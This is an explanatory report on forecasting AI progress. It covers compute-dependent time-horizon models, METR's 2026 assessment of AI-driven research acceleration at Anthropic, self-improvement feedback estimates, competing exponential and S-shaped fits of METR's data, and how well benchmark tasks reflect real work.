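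There are two good replies. First, Ord's ratio comes from one early model, and developers have since had strong reason to find methods that get more from each unit of reinforcement learning. Second, another method may supply the next gain, as Todd argues and as pretraining did in 2026. But even if both replies are right, once pretraining and reinforcement learning each take a large part of the budget, a developer can scale them up only as fast as the budget grows.

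### A forecast that depends on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced the calendar with compute. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve when researchers run experiments, and experiments also need compute. Compute therefore acts twice, directly through training and indirectly through better algorithms:

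growth of horizon = g × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

Here g is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%, and r is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when experimental compute rises by 1%. The paper's estimates are 0.454 for g and, for OpenAI, about 0.95 for r. If algorithms are held fixed, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. If training and experimental compute grow together, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to theirs, so it halves if compute grows half as fast.

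Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and the long-run doubling time for horizons is 207 days. If the growth rate of compute halved in January 2027 and the growth rate of horizons halved with it, each doubling from then on would take 414 days.

| 50% horizon | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves in January 2027 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | April 2028 | July 2029 | 15 months |
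| One working year (2,000 hours) | April 2030 | July 2033 | 39 months |

The slowdown lengthens every remaining doubling, so it delays the later milestone more. It also delays the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon is shorter and more of its doublings fall in the slow period.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at roughly the historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. The projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the date was seven years later than simple extrapolation suggested. They call the scenario primarily illustrative. Its starting point is already out of date, because models released since have been above the old trend, but the finding that slower compute growth delays progress does not depend on the starting point.

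Compute and horizons both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, so they would look proportional even if neither caused the other. For independent evidence, Whitfill and colleagues studied two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose algorithms stay nearly the same while compute varies. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that compute could account for, and 95% after they corrected for models trained on too little data for their size.

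The 30 data points level off slightly at the top. If that bend is real, each further increase in compute yields a smaller gain, and a slowdown in compute growth delays progress more. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the bend, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. An estimate this sensitive to a slight curve is a poor basis for naming a date, but a straight-line forecast will be too optimistic if the points really do level off.

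The model also treats compute as the only bottleneck in research. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth cutting horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could change it a great deal, and Whitfill and colleagues say that their model stops applying if AI labour can drive progress without more compute.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

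In 2025 Kwa and colleagues thought it likely that once horizons reached tens of hours, AI would automate a substantial part of AI research, and that this would shorten the remaining time to a one-month horizon. The best outside evidence on whether that has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

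The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which also draws on other evidence, estimates that the pace has roughly doubled, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks and uses Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025 as the baseline.

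METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the present acceleration in progress. Anthropic's compute grew, but no faster than before. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and stresses that this number is very uncertain. If progress has gone from a pace of 1 to a pace of 2, the estimate implies a pace of about 1.2 without AI's help. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that in METR's view these do not account for how long it has lasted.

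Outsiders cannot check this attribution because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full report would probably not settle the question either.

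The visible evidence is fairly sensitive to method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR also cautions that the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. There are also reasons the estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

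### Other explanations for the acceleration

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), thinks the doubling may have a more ordinary cause, which is that Anthropic obtained the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. The industry's leading scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and OpenAI's models accounted for nearly all of that change. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody attributes the 2024 speed-up to AI agents doing research, because the agents of the time were not good enough.

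If nostalgebraist is right, Ord's argument also applies to Anthropic, and progress there should slow as reinforcement learning becomes too expensive to keep scaling up. This is partly compatible with METR's explanation, since METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration, and the use of AI in research could now be sustaining it. A second break in OpenAI's trend without a new training method would favour METR's explanation. Nostalgebraist's would gain support if Anthropic returned to its old pace while using AI more and more in its research.

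dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and favours a reading in which scores jumped when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, then grew at 1.63 times the earlier slope. A forecaster who mistakes a one-time jump for a steeper slope will predict too much growth, because a jump raises later scores only once, while a steeper slope adds to the gain every year. dprkay also notes that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and are probably versions of the same models, so the chart may have fewer independent points than it appears to. But dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a jump without acceleration. thezvi likewise says that a single jump could explain the scores of the public models alone, but not those of the later internal models.

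### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the pace of research work, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute and algorithms, and AI has sped up progress only in algorithms. If the two contributed equally before, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms depend on experimental compute as well as research labour, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. If these two inputs matter equally, labour must become nine times as productive for algorithms to improve three times as fast.

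The same calculation can be run over the range that METR considers plausible.

| Overall pace of progress | Pace of algorithmic progress | Productivity of research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She roughly estimates that the boost is now tenfold, equivalent to giving a researcher ten days for every calendar day. She notes that Anthropic employees informally report a boost of about twelvefold from the latest internal models.

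That agreement carries little weight. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the employees' answers as very weak evidence because they came from casual polls and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated, with low confidence, that labour had accelerated about 1.55 times, when employees were claiming four. If that estimate was near the truth, a tenfold boost by October would mean that AI's contribution grew enormously within six months. A smaller overall speed-up, or a larger share for causes other than AI, would fit the April estimate more easily.

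### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cotra worries more about compounding, in which better models speed up research and so produce better models sooner. She calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Ramez Naam disagrees in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that the data show no sign of runaway acceleration. He published this in September, before METR released the scores of Anthropic's internal models.

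Suppose that every 1% of improvement from human work and new chips lets AI add another 0.5%, which leads to a further 0.25%, and so on. The total is 2%, so progress runs at twice its former rate and stays there. The strength of the feedback here is 0.5. At a strength of 1, the sum has no limit, and AI could keep progress going without any growth in outside inputs. Above 1, progress would keep accelerating until something else stopped it.

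METR's central estimates are a pace of 2, compared with 1.2 from the other causes alone, which implies a feedback strength of 0.4. The feedback would have to be 2.5 times stronger to sustain itself. If Naam's factor of five to ten is on the same scale, his estimate is a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, enough to raise the pace by 11% to 25%. METR's finding therefore suggests feedback that is stronger than Naam estimated but too weak for an explosion. But this calculation assumes that the effect has levelled off. Feedback above the threshold would also pass through a stage at which progress had only doubled, and one year of data is too little to tell these cases apart.

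The research estimates that Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI imply that 1% more research labour eventually improves algorithms by 0.64%. If 1% better algorithms supply 1% more AI labour, for example because the same chips can run 1% more copies of a model, then the strength on this estimate is 0.64. To reach 1, every 1% improvement in algorithms would have to yield about 1.6% more useful labour. That is conceivable, because a better model may also do work that no number of weaker copies could do. Much of the dispute depends on how much useful labour better algorithms yield, which nobody has measured well.

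METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute for training or experiments, or data would seriously obstruct progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. Its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in this conclusion. Whatever happens in that year, the longer-term limits on chips, power and money still apply. If the feedback from AI speeding up AI research has a strength below 1, it multiplies the growth of the other inputs but cannot replace that growth. If growth in those inputs halved around 2030, progress would eventually slow to half the faster pace that AI had brought it to.

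## Exponential, S-shaped or faster: what the time-horizon data can show

Even with a steady supply of compute, money and data, a forecaster must choose which curve to extend. Exponential, S-shaped and faster-than-exponential curves can all fit the same data closely but give very different dates for human-level AI. Most of the debate is about METR's time horizons, and part of it comes from how METR calculates them.

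### From test results to a trend line

METR starts by fitting a separate curve to each model's results. The model attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then looks for the curve that best predicts the passes from the length of the task. Slightly rearranged, its formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50% for any β. p follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, when plotted against the logarithm of t.

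METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 correspond to an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The formula then gives a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, 91% on a 15-minute task, 80% on a task of just over an hour and 40% on a 24-hour task. These are averages over many tasks. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

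METR then plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line to them. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The series begins in 2019 with GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds. In January 2026 METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228 and remeasured 14 of the models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, old tasks | 50% horizon, new tasks (confidence interval) |
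|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes (1.6 to 7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |
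| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | none | 12 hours (5 to 66) |

The last row includes a correction that METR made in March 2026. The others show the January values, which the correction changed by less.

The doubling time depends on where the line starts.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
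| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means 3.6-fold growth a year, and one of 89 days means 17-fold. The two versions of GPT-4 have almost the same horizon on the new tasks, so a trend line that starts in 2023 includes eight months without progress that a line starting in 2024 leaves out.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, its time-horizon estimates for GPT-4 fell and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The trend over the whole period barely changed, partly because METR kept the old values for the three earliest models.

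### Measuring models at the edge of the test

The newest models have the least certain horizons and the most influence on how steep the trend line looks. Until March 2026, METR's fitting program contained a penalty that made every curve a little too shallow. Removing it lowered the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

A shallow curve can exaggerate a strong model's horizon. The formula predicts almost certain success on trivial tasks, so if a model fails a few of them, the whole curve has to flatten to fit those failures. None of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours, so there are few results on long tasks to constrain the curve, and the flattened curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine.

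The estimated pace of recent progress also depends heavily on a handful of tasks. About 15% of the tasks are public, and when METR left them out, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from about five machine learning research exercises on which the model did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores genuine. Even so, in the six months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 1.75 times on all tasks but only about once on the private ones.

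The human times contain errors as well. METR had measured times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are more likely to be too long than too short, because some tasks rank among the longest only because their times were overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that it is unsure of the size of the effect.

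These errors mostly affect the latest models, so they can make steady growth look like acceleration. They would matter little if they affected every model equally, because a 40% cut is about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months at a doubling time of four months. Most of the alternative methods METR tried lowered recent 50% horizons and raised recent 80% horizons, while staying inside the published intervals.

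By spring 2026, METR's test was nearly too easy to measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model passes almost every long task, the test can't show at what length it would start to fail. Kinniment and colleagues introduced much longer tasks in November to deal with this problem. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information's account of the results, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

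### The S-shaped fit

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons, measured on the old task set, of 15 models that had led the field between 2019 and November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that begins like an exponential, becomes nearly straight and then levels off. The turning point of the fitted curve, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

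Those two errors are weak evidence about which curve is right. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the horizons themselves, while METR fits its line to their logarithms. Without logarithms, a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-2, whose horizon is two seconds, as for GPT-5. So the growth from seconds to minutes, which makes up most of the doublings in the series, hardly affects the fit. On the logarithmic scale, every doubling counts equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are not directly comparable. They also say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and do not offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

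Their curve still implies a ceiling, which can be checked against later models. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its turning point, in this case June 2025. The leading models just before and after that date were o3, at 94 minutes on the old tasks, and Grok 4, at 109 minutes, so the curve should level off at around 200 minutes. By the paper's date, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on those tasks at 289 minutes, although the interval ran from 110 to 1,268. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on the new tasks, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at only about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, whose result METR published eleven days after the paper's date, had a horizon of 12 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's is about a working week.

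Ge and colleagues propose a second model, in which the horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning that later training adds. The base curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to reach its own in June 2026. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection point, so the product can grow less than fourfold after June 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass that limit in January 2027.

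The idea behind this second model is more persuasive than either fit. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first, then slows as each component levels off, and stops growing when the last one does. For example, if three technologies each multiply capability by 2.7 a year while they are improving, together they multiply it by 20 a year. Growth falls to 7.4-fold a year when the first levels off, to 2.7-fold when the second does, and stops when the third does. Todd's account of progress is similar, except that he expects researchers to keep adding technologies, which the data on past horizons can neither confirm nor rule out.

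The data also cannot rule out a plateau further ahead. Suppose the horizon is following a sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, about half a working year. At 12 hours, it would be only 1.2% below the exponential it resembled at the start. With a ceiling of 100 hours, it would be 12% below. Neither gap would be visible, because both are far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. METR chose not to fit a sigmoid partly because, before growth has slowed, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That sensitivity is an equally good reason not to treat the exponential's fit as evidence about whether the horizon will reach 1,000 hours.

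### Knowing that a curve must bend

Exponential growth in the real world always ends, and people often cite this against AI forecasts. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replies that this is true but does not help predict when growth will end. He cites forecasters who repeatedly predicted that a trend was about to flatten. Official projections of solar power assumed year after year that installations would level off, but they kept growing. United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates stabilising in countries where they kept falling. Alexander chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they do not show how often such predictions fail. He also includes a trend that did flatten. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for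 the next one.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will bend is to understand what produces it. An engineer could have worked out the limit of a ramjet, and the chip and electricity calculations in the previous section are attempts to do the same for AI. For anyone who distrusts all such models, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process of unknown cause will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the present era of scaling from 2019, so it has lasted seven years. His version of the rule gives a 7/(7 + t) chance that the trend lasts at least another t years, and therefore a 2/9, or 22%, chance that it ends within two years.

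That number depends on the date you count from. Alexander says a forecaster should count from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Counted from then, the current trend has lasted about two years, which raises the chance of another change within the next two years to 50%. That change could be a further acceleration. The rule gives a reason to doubt anyone who is certain that progress will stop next year, but it doesn't support a confident forecast for 2030.

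### Curves that steepen

Some forecasters expect growth faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. One argument for this is based on METR's definition of the horizon as the task length at which an AI system succeeds 50% of the time. If skilled people could complete more than half of all tasks at any length, given enough time, then the success rate of an equally reliable AI system would never drop to 50%, and its horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity in finite time, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point before AI systems caught up with people.

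However, people also fail at long tasks, and METR bases a task's length only on the people who finished it. If only 40% of professionals complete a certain kind of 20-hour task, an AI system that matches them has a 50% horizon of less than 20 hours. Human-level performance could then correspond to a finite horizon, perhaps a fairly short one, and the curve would not need to steepen to reach it. Deciding between these possibilities requires good data on how often people fail at tasks that take a week or a month.

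A different argument relies on AI speeding up its own development. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that METR's assessment of Anthropic made him much more confident in one part of this feedback loop, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in useful research labour. He thinks it also rules out the strongest claims that a compute shortage would stop extra labour from helping. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, particularly if some new algorithms only become available as training runs grow. He concludes that full automation of AI research is considerably closer than he had believed, but only moderately more likely to set off an intelligence explosion.

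A small change in the assumed shape of the curve has a large effect on later forecasts. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in February 2026 and assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| Each doubling takes | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | July 2027 | June 2029 | never |
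| the same time | May 2027 | July 2028 | never |
| 10% less than the last | March 2027 | November 2027 | June 2029 |

The dates for a working month are within about four months of each other, too close to distinguish with data this noisy. The dates for a working year are 19 months apart. In the last row, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, which is the first doubling time divided by 10%. With a 5% reduction it would take 80 months, until October 2032. The assumed shape can determine the result so completely that the starting horizon has no effect on the date. A model with a horizon of 12 seconds and the same first doubling time would reach an infinite horizon on the same day.

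Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2025, compared the exponential with a hyperbolic curve, which goes to infinity at a finite date, and found the exponential fitted much better. Progress has sped up since. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These numbers fit a continuously steepening curve, but they fit a single change of pace in 2024 nearly as well, because averages over successive periods would include more and more of the faster stretch. *METR Time Horizons* describes a single change, with growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since.

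If doubling times were still getting shorter, they should have fallen again during 2026. METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days, while The Information reported 3.6 months, or about 110 days, in November. The figures come from different tasks, so they do not show that progress slowed, but they give some reason to favor a single speed-up in 2024 over continuing acceleration.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a second measure

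A single benchmark is of little use for studying long trends. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a benchmark can't distinguish bad models from extremely bad ones, which all score 0%, or good models from extremely good ones, which all score 100%. It shows differences only between models that score somewhere in the middle, and models pass through that range quickly. Epoch AI built the ECI to get around this problem.

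The ECI and METR's time horizon are both based on the assumption that success depends on the gap between a model's ability and a task's difficulty. METR measures difficulty by the logarithm of the time humans take to complete a task, so linear growth in the ECI can correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At the index's original rate of about five points per doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months, close to the latest doubling time for the horizon itself.

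This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five-point rule came from comparing the index with METR's horizons. Epoch AI also warns that the 2024 acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

Converting an ECI score into a time horizon becomes risky at the top of the range. Naam uses the leading model's ECI score to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, while Todd put the 80% horizon at about three hours that month. The estimates differ by a factor of nine, or roughly a year of progress at the recent pace. This difference concerns the benchmark horizon, so it is separate from Naam's objection about real work.

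Anthropic's models have been improving faster on the company's own version of the index. According to dprkay, the trend line since October 2025 rises by 29 points a year. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.9 times, which implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. According to thezvi, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. Each revision was upward, as one would expect if progress was accelerating. But an estimate that can change this much in six weeks depends heavily on the last few data points, so extending a slope of 29 points a year for several years would be reckless.

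### Forecasts that have come due

By late 2026, several of these predictions could be checked against measurements. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that much larger reinforcement learning runs might bring models to a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's first measurement above eight hours was for Claude Opus 4.6, released half a year later.

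*AI 2027*, the scenario from the AI Futures Project, included a steepening time-horizon curve. In *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another user pointed out that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. That user did not expect any model released that year to have eight times GPT-5's horizon, and none did. Claude Opus 4.6 reached just over an hour in February 2026, and Todd's figure for September was still only three hours. A third user noted that the scenario also required a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, by the end of August 2025, when the best model had about 75%.

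On the speed of AI research, however, *AI 2027* was too slow. thezvi puts METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. He adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Someone who judged the scenario by its time-horizon curve in 2025 would have thought it much too aggressive and been surprised by the research data a year later.

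Predictions of a slowdown have been no more accurate so far. Time horizons exceeded the sigmoid's predicted ceiling within weeks. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Time horizons are still doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown has not appeared yet, though the forecast period has another year left.

Plain extrapolation can be scored too. About seven months separate Claude Opus 4.6 from GPT-6 Astra. Starting from 12 hours, the doubling times that METR published in January 2026 give these predictions for Astra:

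| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Predicted 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | since 2019 | 25 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 36 hours |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 62 hours |

The reported result was about a working week, or 40 hours, which is closest to the middle row. This supports the exponential, since METR fitted the lines before either model came out. But it is a single test over less than two doublings, with an uncertain starting point and a new set of tasks. A curve whose doubling time grew or shrank by 10% with each doubling would have fitted the result about equally well.

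The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward again after METR's report on Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director and the lead author of *AI 2027*, said in November that an intelligence explosion seemed likely in 2027 after all. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the project has moved in the right direction but slightly too far. He gives a somewhat under 50% chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why anyone's forecast should depend so much on the exact points on Anthropic's chart, when the companies had been describing the same pace for months.

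## Benchmark tasks and real work

Whichever curve they extend, forecasters get their date from the point where it reaches a chosen number of hours. Premise 4 is that some such number amounts to human-level performance. This is a question of construct validity, which is whether a score measures what people take it to measure. A written driving test is a good measure of whether somebody knows the traffic rules, but a much weaker measure of whether they can drive. In the same way, a 167-hour time horizon could be accurate for METR's tasks without showing that a system can do a month of somebody's job.

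### Why benchmark tasks are tidy

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a METR task as a set of instructions, a place to submit the solution and a program that checks whether it passes. People and AI systems get the same setup. This format makes it easy to score thousands of attempts, but it leaves out work that doesn't fit. Lee points out that tasks in a real workplace often depend on other tasks and on other people. It may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change, and colleagues may disagree about the quality of the result.

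Suppose a manager asks why customers are leaving. Much of the work is deciding what to look at and what would count as an answer. To turn this into a benchmark task, a designer has to specify the question, supply the data and write down the correct answer in advance, which removes most of the difficulty. Naam describes the result as a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks, and acknowledges that METR knows about the problem and is working on it.

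The same bias exists in reinforcement learning, so benchmark tasks resemble the tasks that developers train models on. Models are therefore likely to perform better on benchmarks than on work in general, and perhaps to improve faster on them too.

Checking can be laborious even in mathematics, where a computer can verify a formal proof. On 6 October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Most professional work has no formal version for a computer to check, and an error in a business plan, for example, can go unnoticed for much longer.

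Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's graph covers only software and requires only 50% success. A 16-hour horizon does not show that a model can do most of what people do in 16 hours, such as watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. He adds that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years. The narrow range of tasks is a serious problem for premise 4. The 50% bar matters less if 80% success is good enough. METR's 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so they lag by eight to ten months if horizons double every four months. Marcus is right, though, that nobody has comparable data for success rates of 95% or 99%, which many jobs require.

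### Scales without equal steps

Measuring how fast AI is improving requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. Degrees Celsius work this way for temperature, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as from 20 to 30. Probably neither the time horizon nor the Epoch Capabilities Index has this property.

The 50% horizon rose from 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released about three months later. That gain is larger in hours than all the progress from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, but it is only 1.2 doublings, compared with 13.2 for the earlier progress. Doublings seem the more sensible unit, although going from two seconds to four may not be as large a gain in ability as going from 20 hours to 40.

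The ECI has a similar problem, because the size of its steps depends partly on which curve the statistician chooses. Epoch AI uses an S-shaped logistic curve to relate a model's benchmark score to the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty. If three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on the same benchmark, the steps in ability between them are equal on the logistic curve. A slightly different S-shaped curve might fit the scores just as well but make one step larger than the other.

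Benchmarks also change as models improve, because designers usually write tests that the models available at the time can partly pass. If newer tests separate similar models more sharply than older ones did, progress could look faster than it was. The statistical model corrects for this only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. The 2024 acceleration appears in both the ECI and the time horizon, but some of that agreement could come from how people build tests.

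The choice of units affects a forecast made by extending a trend line, although it does not change when a system passes a given threshold. A trend that is straight on one scale curves on another, so a straight line through past results is weaker evidence of a steady underlying process than it appears.

### A statistical study of the METR plot

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to test how well the time a task takes humans predicts whether an AI system will succeed at it. METR typically had about four engineers attempt each task, then averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the 29% of tasks where this did not produce a valid measurement, METR used an expert's estimate.

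METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, so each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's Model 1 replaces the straight line with a flexible curve that never falls and is the same for all the AI systems. Their Model 2 estimates a separate difficulty for each task, with one part that depends on the time it takes humans, one that it shares with related tasks and one that is specific to it.

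Model 2 also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to turn out the same way. In 83% of cases where an AI system tried a task several times, its attempts all passed or all failed. The straight-line method, which treats the attempts as independent, predicts about 60%. Ten attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at ten different tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods by repeatedly fitting them to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the remaining fifth. Both new models were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance for most individual AI systems, so the evidence comes from pooling results across systems.

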